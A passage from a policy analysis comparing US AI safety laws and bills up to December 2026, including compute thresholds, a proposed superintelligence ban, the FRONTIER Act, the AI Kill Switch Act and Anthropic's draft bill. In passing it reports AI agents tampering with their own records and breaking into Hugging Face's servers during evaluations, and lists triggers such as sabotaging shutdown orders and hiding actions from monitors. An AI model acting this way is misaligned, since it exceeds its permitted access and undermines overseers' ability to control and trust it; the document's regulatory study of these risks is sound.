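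Belfield's best argument is that the supply of chips is easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment. Each item on the main international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also expects that regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, with little burden on anyone else. The largest training run of 2030 might take 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could raise.

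That forecast concerns the largest run, but smaller runs have become dangerous enough to matter. Belfield wrote that his plans would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could train on scattered computers. Both have happened to some extent. A threshold that rises with the largest runs would spare universities, but it would also miss an efficient model only a few months behind the leading ones.

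### The laboratories and firms each limit would reach

Princeton University bought 300 H100s for its researchers in 2024. At 40 per cent of top speed, they could perform 10²² FLOP in about a day and 10²⁴ in just over three months. Under the draft agreement, the university could keep them only in a monitored facility, and many of its longer experiments would need approval. It would probably also need a compute licence under ControlAI's plan. A department with one ordinary eight-chip server would not need to register under either plan.

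The table compares the draft agreement, ControlAI's plan and Aguirre's caps with the pause in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The comparison assumes that someone wants to train each model again.

| Case | Size | Draft agreement | ControlAI | Aguirre | Sanders–Casar pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H100s | 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second | No registration | No licence | Below the caps | Not affected |
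| Princeton's cluster | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second | Monitored facility only | Compute licence | Below the caps | Not affected |
| Falcon, 40 billion weights | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | No training licence | Below the caps | Not affected |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | No training licence | Below the caps | Not affected |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | No training licence | Below the caps | Not affected |
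| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Banned | Training licence | Below the caps | Paused |
| Grok 4 (speculative estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Banned | Training licence | Below the caps | Paused |

Evo 2 came from a non-profit research institute and Falcon from a government-backed one in Abu Dhabi, so the draft agreement would affect more than the big AI companies. None of the models reaches Aguirre's training cap. The limits proposed by ControlAI and the Sanders–Casar bill fall between the draft agreement's and Aguirre's, and would cover Llama 3.1 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which is probably the more capable model.

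### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders had already tried to limit another input to AI in March, when he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that his office cited the summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to justify the new bill.

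The Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, but its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of what that means. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page early summary, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that could easily be modified to reach that level. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill text similarly sets the threshold at beating human performance in most domains or tasks.

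GPT-6 Astra may well meet the early definition. It can do a broad range of tasks at least as well as a typical adult, including writing programs, translating, solving mathematical problems and answering questions on medicine or law. The later definition is harder to meet, but whether Astra meets it still depends on which people and tasks officials choose. Astra probably beats a typical adult at most school subjects, but it is much less clear whether it beats experienced professionals at most of their work, such as learning a new job over several months. At Anthropic, people still supervised even the 26 per cent of research that Claude led.

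Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes superintelligence as theoretical AI that would surpass even a system that reasons as well as humans. That is the usual meaning, and Sanders and Casar probably did not intend to ban products already on sale. But a court would start from the definition in the statute. The new department would also have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which under a loose definition could include a model that millions of people use. Changing "match" to "exceed" in the definition helps, but naming the comparison group and the tests would help more.

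A system would also count as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that directly, so officials would have to look for lesser abilities that might lead to it. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan treats self-modification much more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for.

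Deception is too common to be a good test. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person if someone asks it to bluff in a game, and OpenAI's agents tampered with their own records in July. The wording about self-modification is also a poor test. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But the wording would miss a model that writes the training code for its successor, because that model has not modified its own functions, and it would arguably cover an ordinary program that adjusts its own settings.

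### The pause and the new department

The bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by not staffing it, and the Senate could prolong it by refusing to confirm the department's head. The Senate did not confirm a director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, until July 2013, three years after Congress created the bureau.

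The pause would also need to distinguish clearly between developing a model and maintaining one. If a company found that customers could trick its model into helping with cyberattacks, it might have to train the model further to fix the problem. A pause that prevented such training would make the public less safe.

After the pause, licensing would replace the limit on inputs. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. The department would monitor models throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. It could also order companies to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026).

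Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms could apply to certain company decision-makers, and to people outside companies, who violate the law recklessly. A criminal law has to give fair notice of what it forbids, but a researcher could not easily tell in advance whether a model would exceed human performance in most domains. The 10²⁵ limit would be much easier to enforce in a criminal court.

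Violators could also forfeit their intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence. If these included the weights, the government would own the technology the law was meant to stop, and the department would have to guard the weights or destroy them.

### Objections to the bill

Some of the criticism came from people who share the sponsors' fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. A Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, said the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. These employees know more about the systems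 than most people, but their predictions about extinction are still opinions.

A column in Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that advanced AI could be very dangerous but doubts that the federal government could oversee it competently. It cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, but concedes that these don't prove an AI regulator would fail. Its stronger warning is that a member of the president's cabinet would decide which models could go ahead, and might favour companies that supported the president. An independent commission with fixed terms would reduce that risk, as would quick court appeals.

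Other critics oppose a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. Casar replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair answer to companies that want to regulate themselves, but it doesn't address foreign competition. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill does direct the government to seek agreements abroad and use export controls, and Sanders urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi Jinping.

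The bill had not left committee by the November elections, and it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Sanders and Casar had said it should be a top priority for Democrats if they won both houses, which they did. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence rather than rein it in, so a new version would probably need enough votes to override a veto.

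### How limits on inputs compare with custody

Limits on inputs can prevent a dangerous model from existing, which custody of finished models can't do. If the training is large enough, they also apply to models that a company never plans to release, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But a cap on new training doesn't affect models that already exist, such as GPT-6 Astra.

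Chips are easier to check than weights because stealing a chip leaves a gap in the inventory, while copying a file removes nothing. This advantage is greatest when the limit is high. Inspectors could hardly overlook the 80,000 chips needed to reach Aguirre's cap in a year, but enforcing a much lower limit could mean finding a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, which would take good intelligence. Custody of a few unreleased models might be easier to enforce than such a low limit, since officials would at least know which data centres to guard.

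The burden on ordinary computing is the strongest argument against a low limit. Under the draft agreement, a hospital with three eight-chip servers for analysing scans would have to move them to a monitored facility, even if it never trained a large model. A weather service would face the same rule. Custody of the most advanced models would hardly affect either. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually allow more freedom and fewer inspections, but at first inspectors would need continuous physical access.

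A state that takes custody of its best models can keep improving them, so a government that thinks it is in a race will accept custody more readily than a halt, which also needs other countries to stop. Belfield would persuade those countries to stop by offering them access to chips, which should work well with countries that have to import them. It is less likely to work with China, which already makes its own AI chips, even if they are not yet as good as Nvidia's.

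Scher and colleagues' draft would start by giving China an equal part in running the agreement. The two governments would then press other countries with sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt any project that threatened to produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think most countries would join once they understood the risks. A country that did not believe in the danger might see an attack on its data centre as an act of war, so the agreement could cause a serious conflict if the two leading powers misjudged what a foreign laboratory was doing.

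## Laws and bills of 2025 and 2026: which developers they cover and what triggers state action

Limits on chips and training runs apply to anyone who exceeds them, but most of the AI safety laws that American legislatures have passed or seriously considered since 2025 cover only a few large developers. The stricter federal bills would also let officials stop a model if a particular danger arose, so they need one test for who has regular duties and another for when the state can step in.

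### Regulating the company or the model

In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three experts to advise California on governing generative AI. Their study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025. It distinguished ways to decide which developers a law covers, based on the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to make the model (such as training compute), the model's measured abilities, or the model's effects (such as its number of users).

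They were wary of general tests of company size, because a small firm can build a leading model while a large firm from another industry is only experimenting. They thought compute was the best measure of cost for the time being, preferably combined with something else. They also wanted governments to be able to replace a measure that had stopped working, not just adjust its threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues, for example, list Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with about 32 billion weights, among the frontier models of March 2025. If Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the underlying family of models, the rule of thumb gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.5 per cent of the 10²⁶ threshold California adopted three months after the report.

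In the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. They suggested identifying these developers by how much they spend on AI research, for instance $1 billion a year. Much of what can go wrong at an AI company, such as poor security or careless use of an internal model, has little to do with the products it sells. The Hugging Face break-in a year later supports their argument, since the model mainly responsible was never for sale.

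A spending test also goes out of date more slowly than a compute test, because the leading companies tend to spend more as training gets more efficient. But it misses developers who spend less. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at under $6 million, although that leaves out research, staff and the purchase of chips. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, expects the threat of a major attack to come mostly from open-weight models and poorly safeguarded closed ones, according to Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). Some of those models may well come from companies that spend too little to meet a billion-dollar test.

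### The state laws

California combined the two approaches. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, covers any developer that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The law addresses the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely by itself, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

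California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives it no power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

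The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and models distilled from them for more than $5 million. Covering distilled models made sense because a developer can copy much of a large model's ability cheaply. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, including by adopting the $500 million revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

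Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of one of the federal bills groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes in a field the bill would take over.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, thinks such laws leave out the most important requirement, that a developer's safety practices be adequate to the risks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no law requires this, and says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them in the past two years. The criticism fits SB 53 well, because the law requires a company to follow its plan but lets the company write it.

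### A voluntary test of hacking ability

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their most advanced models for review 30 days before full public release. Officials would assess each model's "advanced cyber capabilities" to decide whether it counts as a covered frontier model (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*). The benchmark that sets the threshold is classified.

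Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder to cheat, since a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. It also prevents companies from working out for themselves whether their models are covered, and outsiders from judging whether the threshold is reasonable. That is tolerable in a voluntary scheme, but in a criminal law it would raise the problem of fair notice.

The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold. The 30 days are counted back from a model's release date, and a company that never plans to release its model has no such date.

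The order disclaims mandatory licensing, but companies may not feel free to refuse. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the United States already has something like a licensing system for model releases, but it lacks the published standards, deadlines and appeals that the *Bernstein* judges also found missing from the encryption rules.

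### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would replace this arrangement with written tests and formal orders. Its sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Coverage test | Main duties |
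|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an outside auditor every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
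| Very large | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to its records and models |

An earlier draft, which ArcaMax described, defined large developers only by whether their revenue exceeded $500 million a year. The new test better covers companies that spend heavily before they sell much, but it still requires some revenue. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety plan, even if it was building the world's most capable model.

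A more serious flaw is that the compute threshold can be raised but not lowered by the official who reviews it. The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. If training became six times more efficient each year, a developer could after two years match a 10²⁶ model with 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and the Under Secretary would have no power to cover it. DeepSeek-V3.2 is already below the threshold by a factor of more than 20.

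#### What triggers an order

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a covered model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, even a laboratory with no sales that is exempt from most of the regular duties.

The bill borrows California's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion in property damage. It also borrows most of California's list of causes, and adds help with cyber weapons. It sets a minimum size of harm but no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". A 1 per cent chance of killing 10,000 people might therefore qualify, depending on what a court considers material, but a near-certain chance of killing 40 would not, unless it also threatened enough serious injuries or property damage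 to meet a threshold.

"Imminent" is also vague. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a catastrophic risk is itself a foreseeable danger rather than a harm. A literal reading would therefore include any such danger that exists today, even if the attack might be years away. The sponsors presumably meant something more urgent, and a company challenging an order would certainly argue that they did.

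The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal activity, which is a large exception for anyone worried about concentrated power. If a federal agency took custody of a dangerous model and used it lawfully, the resulting risk would no longer count as catastrophic under the bill.

#### How an order would work

In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, without first notifying the company. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. The provisional order would expire after 45 days or seven days after the decision, whichever came first. Before it expired, the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, giving written reasons, and could renew the final order by making a new finding each time.

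A provisional order and one final order could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months in early 2026, which is slightly shorter, so a similar model might be available to download by the time the Secretary had to justify a renewal. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly working with them, so it would not stop an unconnected company that had already distilled the model.

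No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company might lose 45 days of sales before it could argue to a judge that the Secretary had misjudged the risk. That would be a heavy loss if the Secretary was wrong or was punishing the company for its politics, but a slower procedure would do little to stop a model that was attacking hospitals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

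This would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A president who wanted to take custody of a model on that ground would need a new statute or a different justification.

#### The duty to be safe enough

For the largest companies, the bill partly addresses ARI's complaint about adequacy. The outside verifier must assess whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

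Weighing benefits against risks sounds reasonable, but it could allow some alarming gambles. Suppose a model would add $1 trillion to the economy and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

0.001 × $100 trillion = $100 billion,

a tenth of the benefit, so the model would pass a simple comparison of expected values. Few people would accept those odds from a nuclear power station. The verifier would also have to estimate both the probability and the benefit, and the evidence for each is poor.

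### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, is shorter and focuses on the ability to turn a system off. Its main sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or shut the system down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps if a covered incident occurred.

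A system is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As prices fell, the threshold in FLOP would rise, as with the cost test in SB 1047. But "develop" probably includes failed experiments as well as the final training run, so more systems would be covered than if only the final run counted.

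The company must also offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a system incorporating a covered model, as well as companies that trained one. A company that earns $500 million a year from a coding assistant built on another company's model might therefore have to maintain a kill switch, although it could turn off only its own product.

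Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could change the coverage tests in either direction, and would have to update them every year. This is closer to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended. It would also give one official a lot of discretion, since the factors to consider include anything "the Secretary determines relevant".

The harm needed for an order is much smaller than in the FRONTIER Act. Ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage from a system's unintended behaviour would be enough. Other triggers require no damage: sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down, hiding actions from a monitoring system, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An order would take effect even while the company appealed, and disobeying it could cost $20 million a day.

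#### The exception for testing

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. POLITICO (2026) connected the two events, and in August Lieu told CNBC (2026) that the bill had to pass that year because of unauthorised hacking by AI systems. However, the bill might not have covered the incident.

A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. The exception is useful because researchers regularly try to provoke a model into deceiving them or resisting shutdown. If every success counted as an incident, companies would have to file constant reports and might test less.

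But OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the break-in happened "during internal cybersecurity evaluations", so OpenAI could argue that the agents were taking part in structured testing throughout. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not one. The bill does not define "other structured testing", though, so a court could accept OpenAI's reading. The break-ins during Anthropic's hacking exercises would raise the same question.

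OpenAI could also argue that the bill's duties do not apply to the model mainly responsible, which was for internal use. The bill's definition of a covered company refers to technology that the company offers to others and earns money from. OpenAI is covered because of its commercial models, but it is unclear whether its duties would extend to a model with no customers. The Secretary could settle this by rule, using the power to update the definitions of covered companies and technology. That power does not include the definition of covered incidents, so the testing exception would remain.

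The print of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, so its drafters almost certainly didn't have the incident in mind. They could solve most of the problem now by exempting only behaviour whose effects stay inside the test. The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exemption. It doesn't count deceiving the developer as a serious incident during a test designed to bring out such behaviour, but it counts loss of control wherever it happens.

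Even without the exception, an order could come only after an incident, and it could not recall weights that people had downloaded. The bill requires the company to preserve a model's weights and records after an order. This is useful for investigators, but it isn't state custody because the company keeps them.

### Anthropic's draft and the role of a judge

In October 2026, reports appeared that Anthropic had shown members of Congress a bill it had drafted. The bill grew out of a policy framework the company had published in June. According to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. A laboratory with no product would therefore be covered if its research budget were large enough.

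The draft's trigger uses the same figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but covers only a foreseeable, near-term risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics called the proposal autocratic and accused it of letting technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. This criticism is unfair because the threshold applies to the harm a model might do, so a judge can act before anyone dies, and because California had put the same figures into law a year earlier. Harvard Gazette reports that Casper's group also used the figures to define a major attack, because they already appeared in frontier AI laws.

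A better reason for suspicion is that Anthropic would be subject to the law, and the draft makes it harder for the government to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act does. A company would keep operating while officials prepared their case. Courts can move fast, as in 1979, when a judge temporarily blocked the *Progressive* article within days of the government's request. But that judge could read the article, while a judge in an AI case might have to choose between the company's test results and the government's.

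Anthropic's own documents could provide some of the evidence, including its June warning about Mythos 5 without safeguards. The company would presumably reply that customers get the model only with safeguards, and the judge would have to decide how likely the safeguards were to fail. None of the incidents disclosed by the time of Baker Botts' summary had caused $1 billion of damage or widespread deaths, so the government would be asking the court to act on a prediction of such harm.

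### The Senate draft and bodies for testing

Senate negotiators were meanwhile working on a duty of care, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would apply to the most advanced models and let the government block the release of those it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court.

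A duty of care adapts to new dangers better than a list does, because a court can ask what a careful developer would have done, but it gives developers less guidance in advance. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Judging by the reported terms, the power to block a release would not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

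Others would give testing to a separate institution. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed one, and Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI. Stockbrokers in the United States already have such an organisation. It writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, and a government agency supervises it. All frontier developers would have to join the AI organisation, and they could appeal its decisions first to the supervising agency and then to the courts.

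Such a body could hire engineers at industry salaries and change a test without waiting for Congress. The companies might control it, however, and Lawfare proposes to prevent that by designing its governance carefully. That may be enough for a body that oversees thousands of stockbrokers. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each would have far more influence, and a rule that hurt one would usually help its rivals.

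### Hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, comes closer than any of these bills to treating AI like nuclear material. It would have the government define a scale of AI hazards and require safeguards for each level. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would test it against real incidents.

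The framework models this scale on two existing ones. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories, largely by how much radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could reach. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses four biosafety levels for laboratories. Level 1 suits work with harmless microbes, and level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, requires sealed rooms and either full-body suits or enclosed cabinets.

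The biological scale is the better guide for AI. Experts judge how easily a virus spreads, how badly it harms people and whether a treatment exists, because no instrument measures how dangerous it is. They also consider the procedure. A hospital can test a patient's blood for HIV at level 2, but growing large amounts of the virus requires level 3 precautions. Similarly, a model could have a lower level when it answers questions through a filtered website than when it runs as an agent with internet access and no filters, a difference that a level fixed once at release would not reflect.

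A scale also avoids the all-or-nothing choice of a single threshold. Officials unsure about a model could require somewhat better security without suspending it, and reserve custody for the top level. But six months is very little time to write levels for three threats, two of which have no agreed test. The biological scale works partly because microbiologists can learn from decades of laboratory infections.

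The framework would also place independent examiners inside AI companies, as bank and nuclear regulators do at the firms they supervise. This would address internal models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, better than any test at release, if the examiners had the authority to stop a run.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the rules. In it, "50 people or $1 billion" means killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

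| Rule | Object | Coverage test | Threat | Power of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers | 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 50 people or $1 billion, from weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control | Fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developers | Close to California's | Close to California's | Fines |
| June 2026 order | Models before release | Classified test of hacking ability | Cyberattack | Voluntary review |
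| FRONTIER Act | Developers and their models | 10²⁶ operations; more duties with higher revenue and spending | 50 people or $1 billion, from causes close to California's | Commerce can suspend development, release or internal use |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that sell access to AI | More than $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in annual revenue | Ten deaths, $100 million of damage, or loss of control without damage | Homeland Security can order a shutdown after an incident |
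| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | Very large models, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | 50 people or $1 billion, from three named causes | Commerce can ask a judge to halt a model |
| Senate draft | The most advanced models | No published text | Catastrophic risks | Government can block a release, subject to court challenge |
| *A Safety and Security Framework* | Models | Hazard levels, still to be written | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control | Required safeguards and resident examiners |

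The two House bills use the definition of artificial intelligence in title 15, section 9401. That definition covers spam filters, so the bills rely on other tests to exclude ordinary software. Because both bills use section 9401, adding a definition of Super Intelligence there could change their scope.

The table below shows how these laws and bills apply to the five systems from the statutory definitions, with GPT-6 Astra as the general-purpose model and Evo 2 as the DNA-design model. The last row adds the research model that OpenAI was testing in July.

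| System | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act, emergency order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, unless a company built it on a covered model |
| Chess engine | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bank's credit-scoring model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Evo 2 | Not covered: the test is for hacking | Not covered: too specialised and too small | Not covered: far below the cost test |
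| GPT-6 Astra | Covered if it passes the test and OpenAI takes part | Covered if training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Covered if it meets the cost and revenue tests |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Missed: no planned release | Covered if training used more than 10²⁶ operations | Doubtful: no customers, and the incident began in a test |

All three rules do not cover conventional software, a great improvement on the definition they start from, unless the product runs on a large model. For example, an email company that used a covered general-purpose model to filter spam, and earned enough from it, might fall under the Kill Switch Act.

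None of the three covers Evo 2 either. Assuming Meta's efficiency and a price of $2 per chip-hour, training it would have cost about $3.6 million, less than 4% of the Kill Switch Act's threshold. The omission reflects a choice about threats as much as size, because the FRONTIER Act names biological weapons but covers only general-purpose models. A separate biological test, like the one in Biden's order, would at least bring models like Evo 2 to an official's attention.

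The case of the research model shows why it matters what a rule covers, since only the FRONTIER Act clearly extends to internal use. Even under that bill, the Secretary would have had to find a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage before acting. In June, the known facts were an alert and some forbidden internet access, so a cautious official might well have waited. The bill's reporting duty would probably have done more good because it applies to loss of control without any minimum damage, but it works only if the company recognises what has happened.

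### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of the federal bills had become law by the start of December, and any that don't pass before the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm also expects Lieu to keep pressing for the Kill Switch Act.

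The FRONTIER Act may return in a stricter form. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws weaker than itself, so California could keep or write tougher rules. It would also require more incident reports, as well as disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. The disclosure and audits would cover research inside a company, which a test at release can't do, and would begin to supply the figures that Cunningham and colleagues want published.

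Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to go further and plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until a set of federal safeguards exists, according to news reports cited by Crowell & Moring. The ban would need a test for that capability, and there is no agreed test. Amodei's December essay, which proposed speed limits on self-improvement, compulsory testing and evaluators working inside the companies, faced the same difficulty. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, replied that the measures needed to block models above a capability threshold were still in development, and that nobody could enforce such a block until they existed (Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*).

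Thune and Cruz, the Senate draft's leading authors, will also lose their majority in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everybody votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override Trump, they would need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The state laws don't face this obstacle, so from January 2027 a large developer will have to comply with New York's rules as well as California's, whatever Congress does.

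## State control of weights and companies: acts and proposals to 2026

While Congress debated these bills, the American government used older export and military purchasing laws against one developer, Anthropic. In June 2026, one of the government's orders led the company to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, but no official took possession of the weights. Several politicians and writers want the state to go much further, with proposals ranging from taking half of the AI companies' shares to taking over the companies entirely.

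### The 2025 export rule on weights

The Commerce Department first put model weights under export control in January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency. Its AI Diffusion Rule mainly covered chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States or eighteen close allies could still keep such weights in most countries if they met security conditions.

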